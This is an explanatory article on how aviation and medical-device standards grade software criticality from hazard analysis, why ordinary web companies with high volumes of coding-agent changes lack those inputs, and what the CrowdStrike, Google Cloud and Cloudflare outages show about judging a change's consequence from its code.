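# Classifying the consequence of code changes without a system hazard analysis

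## Where does software criticality come from in avionics and medicine?

Software criticality is the grade that a safety standard gives software according to the harm its failure could cause. In aviation, the grades run from level A, for software whose failure could bring down an airliner, to level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Medical device software has three classes, A to C, which run in the opposite order, with C the most serious. More serious grades require more work from developers, including more thorough testing and more documentation.

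Engineers derive the grade from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a judgement of how bad each would be. A hazard here is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Most software has never had such an analysis. People who review the code behind an online shop or a payroll service have no grade to work from, so they decide from experience how closely to check each change. This is harder now that companies use coding agents, AI systems that write, test and submit code changes with little or no step-by-step direction. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so someone has to choose which changes get a careful human reading, and choosing sensibly requires some estimate of the harm each could do. Aviation and medicine have a settled procedure for making that estimate.

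### From an aircraft function to a software level

Several linked documents describe aviation's procedure. ARP4754B covers aircraft and system development, and ARP4761A covers the accompanying safety assessment. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued the current editions of both in December 2023. DO-178C, from the US body RTCA, covers software. All are formally guidelines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises them as acceptable ways of meeting its rules, and nearly all civil aircraft programmes follow them.

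The assessment begins with the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on a runway or showing the pilots their speed. For each function, engineers ask how it could fail, for example by stopping altogether or by continuing with a false result that nobody notices. Each of these is a failure condition, and its severity depends on how it would affect the aircraft and people, given the phase of flight and the weather. The severity classes and probability limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the letters are the corresponding software levels.

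| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
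| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The probability limits suit hardware, whose parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. A design error in software has no comparable rate, because it stays in the code without effect until particular inputs trigger it. Testing cannot rule out such errors either, since the FAA notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. Its guidance therefore relies on development assurance, meaning planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors, and it ties the rigour of that work to the severity of the possible effects. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision, and at level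 A, they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

A typical airliner cockpit has a primary display for each pilot and a standby instrument as backup. The FAA's guidance on cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014), gives sample classifications for display failures. It classifies false airspeed on the standby instrument as major if the primary displays still work. False airspeed on both primary displays is catastrophic when combined with the loss of the warning that the aircraft is flying too slowly or too fast, because the two displays may well agree with each other and no alarm would alert the pilots to an unsafe speed.

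For example, one function is to show airspeed to the pilots. The failure condition is false airspeed on both primary displays, combined with the loss of a warning. Its severity is catastrophic, which requires level A. Engineers trace which components supply the function, such as the software that converts air pressure into a speed and the software that draws the number on the screen, and pass the level down to them. DO-178C then applies to the software at that level.

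The level of the standby instrument's software depends on what the instrument backs up, and on whether both could fail from the same cause. The standby's own failure is only major, which alone would suggest level C. But the same table also classifies false airspeed on one primary display combined with a failed or false standby as catastrophic, and the crew may then be unable to tell which reading is correct. The FAA wants the analysis to show that the standby is independent of the primary instruments, including in its software design. Copying one airspeed routine into both instruments could undermine that independence, even if the routine itself is unchanged.

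Classifying severity requires judgement at several points. The guidance rates the loss of all primary airspeed displays from major to hazardous, depending on the architecture. Its classifications are only examples, and a severity may move up if the crew has fewer ways to cope or down if it has more. Where the severity is in doubt, a manufacturer may have to test the failure with pilots in a simulator.

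### From an injury to a safety class

Medical device makers reason in much the same way under two standards. ISO 14971 (current edition 2019) covers risk management for the whole device, and IEC 62304 covers developing and maintaining its software. The concept of a hazardous situation links the two. *Amendment 1* (2015) to IEC 62304 defines it, in words taken from ISO 14971, as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For example, a drug that can stop a patient's breathing is a hazard even in a locked cupboard, but the hazardous situation arises when a pump connected to a patient is delivering too much of it.

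An infusion pump delivers fluids or drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* gives 0.1 mL an hour as an example of a very low rate, and describes a small computer that controls the pump mechanism, sensors and alarms. Software faults in these pumps are a known problem. *Ambulatory chemotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment given outside the hospital ward, describes how a pump could register 10 mL an hour as 100. It also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 56,000 reports of adverse events linked to infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, though these include mechanical faults and programming errors as well as faulty software.

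Suppose the tenfold error occurs in a pump that delivers an opioid for pain. The hazardous situation is a patient receiving ten times the prescribed rate. The possible injury is that the patient stops breathing, which can kill. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* summarises the three classes that the manufacturer then chooses from:

- Class A applies if a software error cannot lead to a hazardous situation, or if other measures keep the resulting risk acceptable.
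- Class B applies if the risk remains unacceptable and the possible injury is not serious.
- Class C applies if the risk remains unacceptable and the possible result is serious injury or death. An injury counts as serious if it threatens life or needs medical intervention to prevent permanent harm.

Without further protection, the pump's rate software belongs in class C. The manufacturer cannot argue that the error is improbable, because the standard assumes for classification that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, says manufacturers often misread this rule. The manufacturer can, however, change the device. *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* notes that hardware or other mechanisms that reduce the risk of injury can lower the software's class. If a mechanical limiter held the flow to a rate that could do no serious harm, the same rate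 software might move down to class B or even A.

The current edition of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 text with the 2015 amendment. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a planned second edition that would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, the lower corresponding roughly to class A and the higher to classes B and C. In July 2026, the Johner Institute did not expect a final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029.

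### Why the grade is not in the code

In both industries, before engineers grade any software, they ask what the aircraft or device does and how badly people could be hurt if it went wrong. The severity of that harm sets the grade, which then passes down through the function to the software items that implement it. Someone who had only the source files for the airspeed routine or the pump's rate calculation could judge whether they were well written, but could not work out that the first was level A and the second class C. Those grades depend on facts about the pilots, the drug, the backup instrument and the flow limiter, which are not in the code.

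The window manager in a cockpit display decides which information appears in which part of the screen, and it need not contain any flight logic. Yet the FAA advises developing it to a level at least as high as that of the most critical function in any window. If one window shows level A information, the window manager is level A too. Adding a window could therefore raise the window manager's level even if its code hasn't changed.

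A low grade can also depend on facts outside the software. Passenger entertainment systems have no safety effect when they fail, and the FAA accepts much lighter testing for them, but only if the manufacturer shows that the system, working or broken, does not interfere with equipment that does affect safety.

### What an ordinary web product lacks

A company that runs a website cannot simply adopt this procedure, because much of what the procedure takes as input does not exist there.

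Regulated products have a fixed intended use. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) describes the purpose of an infusion pump as pumping fluids into a patient in a health care facility in a controlled manner. A general messaging service has no fixed use, so one customer may arrange lunch with it while another calls doctors to a ward. An outage would be far more severe for the second customer, but the company may never learn how either one uses the service.

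Software without a system hazard analysis also lacks an agreed list of losses. In aviation, the manufacturer and the authority agree on the complete set of failure conditions for a cockpit display. Medical device makers can borrow part of this work. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* describes a sample hazard analysis for a generic pain pump, published for others to refine and extend, and FDA researchers published *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (2010). Makers can share these analyses because pumps with the same job tend to hurt people in similar ways. At an online shop, the lawyers might name a leak of customer records as the worst outcome, the finance team double charging, and the engineers a day offline, and often nobody has asked them to agree.

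Even with such a list, the company would need to know which components could cause each loss. Aircraft engineers allocate functions to systems and then to items of hardware and software, so they have a record of which programs could lead to a catastrophe. Few web companies keep such a record. Invoices, login expiry and the deletion of old accounts may all depend on a small library that formats dates, and its authors may know about only one of these uses.

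The last missing input is a stable configuration. When the FAA asks for evidence that a catastrophic failure is not anticipated in service, it means service in aircraft built to an approved design and operated and maintained under approved procedures. The analysis describes that design, and certified developers have to reassess the effects when they change it. A web product may change many times a day, and its suppliers may change their own services without notice. A conventional analysis would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

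### Terms for the harm a change could do

In ordinary codebases, the change is the natural unit to grade, since reviewers see changes. A pull request is a code change that a person or a coding agent submits for checks and review before it joins the main code. Engineers at Meta call it a diff. "Blast radius" is the informal term for the damage a faulty change could do, but it tends to conflate several questions.

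Consequence here means the combination of severity, reach and reversibility. Severity is how bad the worst credible loss would be. Reach is how many other components the change can affect because they call or otherwise rely on the changed code. Reversibility is how quickly and completely the effects can be undone. For example, restoring the previous version fixes a misplaced button but doesn't undo emails sent by mistake.

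The certified industries have counterparts to all of these, under different names. Reach corresponds loosely to tracing functions and shared causes between components. Reversibility partly corresponds to the crew's chance to notice and correct a failure, which can lower the severity class of a display fault. Reversibility probably matters more on the web, where a team can often withdraw a bad release within minutes.

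Likelihood is the probability that a change is faulty and causes an incident. If a team combines likelihood and consequence into a single score, a change that is almost certainly correct but could destroy every customer's records may rank alongside a careless change to a help page, although the two need very different review. Scoring likelihood and consequence separately also keeps the team from mistaking good test results, which make a fault less likely, for evidence that a fault would do little harm.

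## Why does continuous deployment strain certification-style review?

Continuous deployment means releasing code changes to users soon after they pass their checks, often many times a day. Manufacturers of certified products instead gather changes into a release and compare it with a version the regulator has already accepted. They use a change impact analysis to work out which parts of the system the changes could affect. The result determines how much they must retest and whether the regulator needs to see the changes before they ship.

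### How certified software changes

In aviation, the analysis starts from a baseline, a released version of the software. Under the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), engineers list the problems they intend to fix and the functions they are adding. They then check whether anything else has changed, such as the software level, the development tools, the processor or the configuration data. They also look for unedited parts of the software that the change affects.

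The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), which later guidance has superseded, has a longer list of checks. Engineers trace the change through the requirements, design, code and tests, and follow the data that passes between components. They also confirm that the program has enough spare memory and processing time, since a margin below about 5% for memory or 10% for time could affect safety. A new compiler setting also counts as a change, because it can alter the program that runs on the aircraft even if the source code stays the same.

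Suppose engineers change how an airspeed routine smooths its readings. They retest the routine and the display and low-speed warning that depend on it. Under the order's rules for older systems, the unedited components may not need new evidence that tests exercise all their internal code, but they do need tests showing that they still exchange data correctly and meet their requirements. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) keeps the principle that the impact analysis determines what verification the modified software needs.

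The regulations divide changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major. According to the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. The FAA can accept minor changes under an agreed method before receiving supporting data.

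The number of edited lines does not determine whether a software change is major or minor, and the 2003 order rules out using it to decide. For example, reformatting maintenance information may be minor however many lines it takes, while a one-line edit to the speed at which a warning sounds could well be major.

Medical devices have a similar division. Many reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold there. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which the FDA still listed as final in June 2026, explains when a modified device needs a new submission. The law requires one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major difference to the intended use.

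A change that only strengthens security or returns the device to its cleared specification usually needs no new 510(k). For other changes, the manufacturer considers whether the change creates a risk of serious harm that existing protections do not cover, whether it alters a protection against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. A fix that makes an infusion pump's display match its cleared specification would probably need only internal records, while raising the pump's maximum delivery rate would probably need a new 510(k).

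If the assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the FDA expects a submission even when every routine test passes. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer should judge the risk by severity alone, much as under IEC 62304.

Device makers compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with their latest release, which also protects against gradual drift. Suppose the FDA cleared a pump that sounds an alarm after 10 seconds of blocked flow, and five updates each add two seconds. Each update looks trivial on its own, but together they double the delay. The FAA likewise considers earlier design changes when deciding whether a new one is significant. A pull request normally shows only the difference from the current code, so its reviewer would see only a two-second change each time.

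### Too many changes to read

Few ordinary companies have an approved version to compare with, and their code changes much more often. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) includes a chart of merges to the company's monorepo, the single large repository that many of its teams share. The chart shows about 1,000 merges on weekdays in January, 17,000 in early September and 30,401 on 9 September, which suggests that 30,000 was a peak rather than a typical day.

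The table shows how much reading this would require if each change took one reviewer 15 minutes and reviewers read changes for eight hours a day.

| Changes per day | Reviewer-hours per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (average in May 2026) | 625 | About 80 |
| 17,000 (early September) | 4,250 | About 530 |
| 30,000 (near the September peak) | 7,500 | About 940 |

The 15 minutes is an assumption, and many changes are probably quicker to read, but a reviewer who also had to carry out a change impact analysis would need far longer. Even deciding which changes need a proper reading, at one minute each, would take 500 hours for 30,000 changes, or about 63 people working full time. A company with that many changes needs software to do most of the sorting.

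Changes are also getting bigger. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per human-landed diff rose 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer rose 51% over the same period, and the company attributes more than 80% of that growth to coding agents. If both increases applied to the same diffs, each developer would be producing about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). This estimate is rough because the line count covers only human-landed diffs.

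The growth extends beyond the AI companies. Willison describes a conference keynote chart that shows 220 million pull requests merged per month in 2026 on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Many of those must belong to personal projects that never had a reviewer, so the figure is better evidence of the supply of code than of a shortage of reviewers.

Merge counts overstate the contrast with certified software in one respect, because regulators do not examine every edit either. The FDA notes that each changed line of code need not count as a separate change to the device, and an aircraft manufacturer can analyse a whole release against its baseline. A web company could batch its changes in the same way. But at 17,000 merges a day, one working week's release would contain 85,000 changes, and engineers would have a very large number of possible causes to check when something broke. Small,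 frequent releases make faults easier to trace, which is one reason companies adopted continuous deployment.

### What waiting does to a change

At Meta, the share of diffs that receive a review within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of diffs waiting. A small shortage of reviewers can produce a long queue. If a team can review 1,000 changes a day and 1,100 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 50 working days it holds 5,000 changes, and a new one waits about five days.

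Certified industries plan for waits like this and much longer ones. An application to change an airliner's approved design stays valid for five years. A medical device maker may not sell a modified device that needs a new 510(k) until the FDA clears it, although it can release unrelated changes in the meantime. Manufacturers can tolerate such waits when they schedule releases far ahead. Waiting is much harder for an online service, where the delayed change may fix a fault that is already harming customers.

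Delay can also make the review less reliable. At 17,000 merges a day, a change that waits two days joins a codebase with 34,000 changes that its author had not seen. Some of them may conflict with it even if they touch different files. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes one defence. The team, which builds Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its code in a separate repository and uses a merge queue, which reruns automated checks on the latest code with the new change applied.

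Machines can repeat checks far more often than people can. Anthropic's automated testing involves about 25 million checkouts of its code a day, according to a passage that Willison quotes. But a person who approves a change will rarely reread it two days later, because thousands of other changes have arrived since.

### Why classifications go out of date

Even with enough reviewers, keeping classifications accurate would still be a problem, because a component can need reassessment when its own code has not changed, as with the cockpit window manager.

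In another example from the FAA's 2003 order, a manufacturer wants to install an air data computer, which measures quantities such as airspeed and altitude, in a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet. The FAA had approved the computer for piston-engined aircraft flying below 14,500 feet. The software is the same, but its operational use is so different that the original approval no longer suffices.

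In an ordinary codebase, the equivalent can happen in a single merge. Suppose a company has rated its date-formatting library as low consequence because only a help page uses it. A coding agent then writes a billing feature that uses the library to calculate invoice due dates. The library's rating is now wrong, although none of its files has changed and its owners may never have seen the pull request. The new relationship appears in the dependency graph, which shows which components rely on which others, but a person or a tool has to check for it.

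If only 1 in 100 merges added a dependency between components, 30,000 merges a day would add 300 dependencies. Most would probably not change any rating, but a quarterly review of ratings would still start from a dependency graph that had changed thousands of times since the last review.

A program can rebuild the dependency graph after each merge, so a company can keep its estimate of a change's reach reasonably current. Severity is harder to update, because the graph can show that billing now calls the date library, but not that a wrong due date would trigger late fees or that customers have started using those invoices as tax records. In aviation, a change to the assumptions behind a certificate automatically counts as significant. An ordinary company can apply such a rule only if it has written down its assumptions.

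### Limiting harm after release

Web companies accept that some faulty changes will be released. They try to expose few people to each one and withdraw it quickly, rather than examining every change closely before release.

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a small share of users or machines, watch for errors, and widen the release if nothing breaks. They may also put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off in the running product without a new release. If something goes wrong, they can turn off the flag or roll back to the previous version.

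Meta releases changes in stages, and its engineers monitor logs afterwards so they can roll back if necessary. On the Claude Code team, new features start behind a flag, and Anthropic staff use them first. The team then releases them to users on the latest version, and later to those on a stable version that updates less often. The feature's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems throughout.

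There is some evidence that staged releases can work alongside rapid growth. Wang reports that merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from staged releases, because the team also relied on automated review and other checks. A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer bad changes. If merges exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still rise by 20%. The revert rate also includes only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo.

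A staged rollout limits how many users a common fault reaches, but its main weakness is that it can miss rare faults. Suppose a service has a million users and releases a change to 1% of them. A fault that affects everyone who receives the change reaches 10,000 people instead of a million, and engineers will probably see it within minutes. Suppose instead that the fault affects only 1 user in 100,000, perhaps because it needs an unusual account setting. The chance that anyone in the trial group encounters it is about 10%, so about 90% of the time the trial shows no problem and the engineers release the fault to everyone.

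Some harm also remains after a successful rollback. If a change exposes customers' medical records, restoring the old code stops the leak but cannot retrieve copies that strangers have already made. A small rollout may limit how many people are affected, but those people permanently lose the privacy of their records.

Rolling back a release restores the previous version of the program but does not repair records that the faulty version corrupted. Engineers might recover the data from a backup, but they would then have to reconstruct every legitimate order or payment made since that backup. If the fault had been rounding invoices incorrectly for a month, recent backups would contain the same errors. The old version may also be unable to read data that the new version wrote.

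Money sent to the wrong account may come back if the recipient or the bank cooperates, but the company's software can't guarantee that. A recipient who has spent or moved the money may be impossible to pursue.

Releasing a change to fewer users does not always limit the damage to shared data. A clean-up job that runs on one server out of a thousand can delete a table that all thousand use. A 1% rollout offers very little protection against such a change, and a backup or a confirmation step before deletion would do more. Staged rollout works for faults that show up quickly, stay within the trial group and cause no lasting damage, as a great many faults in web products probably do. A company still has to identify the changes that could cause other kinds of loss before it releases them.

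### Approving a class of changes in advance

Regulators have also had to deal with frequent updates, particularly in medical devices that contain AI, whose makers may want to retrain the software as new data arrives. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. According to FDA slides, the plan's legal basis is section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

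Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts:

- a description of the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA published an earlier edition in December 2024. In that edition, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the update procedure. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make each listed modification without another submission.

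For example, a plan for software that assesses photographs of moles might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new photographs, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of test cases did not fall. If the manufacturer later wanted the software to recommend treatment, the plan would not cover that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan can still require a new submission. Such plans may also spread beyond AI, since an FDA draft from August 2024 applies the idea to devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

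Aviation has an older arrangement with some of the same advantages. Under the 2003 order, a manufacturer could ask the FAA to approve its procedure for sorting software changes into minor and major, and then use it for every proposed change. The FAA reviewed the procedure periodically instead of overseeing the development of each minor change. But equipment with a change that the manufacturer considered minor was still not supposed to fly until the FAA or its representative agreed that the change was minor.

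These schemes weaken the claim that certification-style review cannot handle a high volume of changes at all. Reviewers can apply the time-consuming judgement to a class of changes, then use quicker checks to confirm that each change belongs to it. An ordinary company could do the same without a regulator, and Meta's RADAR system already approves some automated edits on this basis. If such classes covered 95% of 30,000 daily changes, people would still have to read 1,500. At 15 minutes each, that would take 375 hours a day, or about 47 full-time reviewers instead of 940.

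It is hard to decide which classes of change are safe to approve in advance. A device maker can base its impact assessment on the hazards it has already identified, and the FDA examines the result. A web company usually has no such list. It might approve all edits to text files in advance, reasonably assuming that they only change wording, and later discover that one of the files holds the bank account number to which customers send payments.

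## Can the harm a change could do be read off the code?

Safety engineers have a well-known argument that a program cannot work out how much harm a fault could do, or at least how severe that harm would be, by reading the proposed change or the component it touches. This is mostly right, but code holds more evidence about harm than the argument implies. That evidence is always available, because a company has its code even when it has no hazard analysis.

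### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies engineering accidents, holds that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and not to any single component. Google's reliability engineers have adopted this view. In an article for the computing association USENIX, they explain that the diagrams of data flow between services that they had long relied on do not show which components could cause a critical outage and which only minor trouble, or whether an interaction that is safe in one context is unsafe in another.

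*Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) retells one of Leveson's cases. During a training exercise, a fighter pilot was supposed to fire a dummy missile at another aircraft. The pilot selected the tube that held the dummy and fired, but the plane launched a live missile. An antenna was in front of the dummy, and the aircraft had a system that switched to another missile if something blocked the chosen tube. Every part worked as designed. Someone reviewing the missile selection code would probably have thought the automatic switch was sensible, since in combat a pilot with a blocked tube wants a different missile.

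Nolan compares this with an outage at Reddit in August 2016. Engineers had turned off the autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers, while they worked on the service that supplied its data. The program that managed the site's configuration turned the autoscaler back on, and the site went down, though again no component was broken.

The same reasoning applies when two products share code. Suppose a function takes a location and returns the five nearest places from a list, and a bug makes it occasionally leave out the nearest one. In an app for finding coffee shops, a customer walks an extra street. In an ambulance dispatch system, the closest free ambulance stays parked while another drives across town. The function and the pull request that introduced the bug could be identical in both products.

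This argument shows that a component's code is not enough to establish severity, but it leaves open how much the code can contribute. Engineers can still grade a component once someone has worked out the grade from the system, as aircraft manufacturers do. The argument applies less to reach, which depends largely on the code. Reversibility is somewhere in between, because code may show that a function deletes customer records but not whether anyone has tested the backups.

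### What the code does show

Some operations are dangerous in almost any product. If a change calls a payment provider, deletes a database table or gives a new group access to customer records, a reviewer can guess the possible loss without knowing much about the company. A simple text search finds many such operations. A language model can also use the surrounding names and comments. For example, a function called "set infusion rate" probably belongs to a medical pump.

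Searching code for operations such as payments and deletions is much better for flagging a change as possibly harmful than for showing that it is safe. A date-formatting library may contain no payment call even though billing depends on it. A change to a time limit, a rounding rule or the order of a list could also do harm without containing anything a search would catch. Searches also produce false alarms, such as flagging a deletion command that only clears a temporary table after a test.

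Suppose 2% of a company's 30,000 daily changes could do serious harm if faulty, and a scanner flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they show how useful an imperfect scanner could be.

| | Could do serious harm | Could not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 1,470 | 1,950 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 27,930 | 28,050 |

About one in four flagged changes could do serious harm, compared with about one in 234 of the others, so the flag would be a good way to decide what to read first. It wouldn't justify skipping the rest, because 120 changes a day that could do serious harm would then go through unread. Most of those would presumably be correct and do no damage.

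A real scanner would probably be worst at detecting harm that comes from an interaction between components, because each component may contain nothing suspicious. Several of the largest recent outages began with such an interaction.

### Three routine changes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers with deep access to Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent this software two new rules for detecting attacks that misuse a Windows feature for passing data between programs. In explaining what went wrong, CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template for these rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

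The mismatch had existed since a release in February. It had caused no trouble because every earlier rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike did not release such rules in stages at the time, and the update disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online.

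A reviewer would have seen two matching rules in a data file, of a kind that CrowdStrike had already released several times without incident. The rules fitted the template, so an automatic validator passed them. CrowdStrike correctly points out that such content is "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but a kernel driver read the data, and a fault in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can stop the whole computer. New versions of the driver went through Microsoft's certification tests with the latest content files at the time, so the tests could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

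Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with data. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report for Ventrata's customers, whose orders and payments the outage had disrupted. The failure was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The staged rollout could not reveal the fault in the new code because no policy yet existed that would make the faulty part run. Two weeks later, a policy change with some fields accidentally left blank entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it tried to read the blank fields.

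Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the new check within 40. But in one large region, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The harmful change was a small amount of policy data with some blank fields. A reviewer might never have seen it, since a database entry does not have to go through a pull request. Anyone comparing the two changes by size or type would have worried more about the code released in May, which had an off switch and had apparently gone through a staged rollout without problems.

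Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made explicit the indirect access that database users already had to certain tables. One program's query listed a table's columns without specifying the database, so after the change it also returned columns from the underlying tables, and its results contained duplicates.

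The program used those results to build a file of features, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network to respond quickly to new kinds of bot. It normally used about 60 features, and its traffic software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed.

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but whenever an updated part of the database produced the file, the faulty version went out to the whole network. Good and bad files alternated for a while, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Core traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the first errors.

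The permission change might well have attracted a reviewer's attention, because granting access is one of the operations a scanner would check for. But the reviewer would have considered the wrong loss, asking whether anyone could now read data they shouldn't, when the users already had that access. The feature file was a list that one program generated for another, and people would not normally review it.

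The file also harmed some customers more than others. Websites on Cloudflare's newer traffic software showed error pages. The older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. Sites on the older software that did not use the scores were unaffected. The severity for a particular site depended partly on the rules its owner had chosen, so even Cloudflare could not have determined it from the file.

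The outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare show that a company can't safely skip review just because a change is short or contains only data. Small changes may still be less dangerous than large ones on average. These three outages are well documented because they were so large, and nearly all of the many small changes these companies make do no noticeable damage. A similar failure occurred in February 2026, when a configuration change to a safety filter that all Gemini models share caused errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026).

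In each case, someone could have worked out from the code that a fault might spread widely, by tracing CrowdStrike's rules to the kernel driver or Cloudflare's feature file to the software on every server. But they would have had to read code that the change did not touch.

### Grades for software with no known final use

Standards bodies have faced a similar problem, because suppliers often write software without knowing where it will be used. There are at least four ways of grading software without a full hazard analysis. The first comes from FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard from NIST, the US standards institute. Others come from ISO 26262, which covers safety in road vehicles, and IEC 62304, the medical software standard.

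| Scheme | What replaces the hazard analysis | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's definition of critical software | A list of technical attributes | A product, taking account of its direct dependencies |
| FIPS 199 | The kinds of information involved | Types of information, then the system that holds them |
| Safety element out of context (ISO 26262) | Written assumptions about future use | A component |
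| Default class (IEC 62304) | An assumption of the worst | A device's software, until the manufacturer classifies it |

None of them grades a change.

NIST wrote its definition in 2021 under Executive Order 14028, an order on federal cybersecurity. Young (2021), in *Protecting Critical Software Through Enhanced Security Measures*, told government agencies to apply it. Software is critical if it, or a component on which it directly depends, has at least one of these attributes:

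- it runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges;
- it has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or to industrial equipment;
- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

An engineer can check most of these criteria without knowing who will use the product, and the criteria would have done fairly well at identifying the software behind the three outages as critical. NIST's critical categories include security software for individual computers, such as CrowdStrike's. Google's Service Control and Cloudflare's traffic software would probably qualify too, since both control access to other systems. But the definition would have given CrowdStrike's product the same grade on 19 July as on any other day, so it wouldn't help someone choose which of that day's changes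 to read.

Under the rule about dependencies, a plain reporting tool becomes critical if it contains a component that manages passwords. That is a sensible precaution for a buyer, but someone grading a change to a library needs to consider the programs that use the library, which the rule does not cover. A date-formatting library has none of the five attributes, so on its own it would not count as critical even if every login system in the company relied on it.

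NIST considers context as well as software's attributes. Its definition excludes software that an organisation uses only for research or testing, so the same program may be critical in one organisation but not in another. In *Software Security in Supply Chains*, NIST also tells agencies that the definition may inform the criticality judgements in its existing guidance but should not replace them.

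The definition still appears to be in force, but the government has not finished the scheme around it. Young gave agencies 60 days to identify their critical software and a year to protect the first categories, leaving cloud software and development tools for later. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was supposed to publish the authoritative list of categories. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that CISA do so promptly, but in January 2026 NIST still described the list as forthcoming.

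Later policy has changed the rules around the definition more than the definition itself. NIST's *Executive Order 14306* describes a June 2025 order that amended two other cybersecurity orders but not 14028. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (January 2026), Vought rescinded two later memoranda on software supplier security and told agencies to set requirements that match their own risks. The new memorandum does not mention Young's instructions or NIST's definition.

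FIPS 199 rates a system by the information it handles instead of by its software. For each type of information, an agency considers what would happen if outsiders read it, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. The impact is low if the effect on the organisation or individuals would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system's rating for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability is the highest among its types of information.

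One of the standard's examples is a power plant control system that holds sensor readings and routine administrative data. The standard rates the administrative data low on every measure. False or missing sensor readings could be far more serious, so the whole system rates high for integrity and availability. If the plant used that rating to sort code changes, an edit to an administrative form would rank as high as an edit to the code that processes the readings.

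FIPS 199 depends more on context than NIST's attributes do, because the agency has to know what information it holds and what losing it would mean. An online shop could apply the same idea with fairly little effort by labelling its databases. A change that writes to the customer address database would then carry a warning that might not be apparent from the code.

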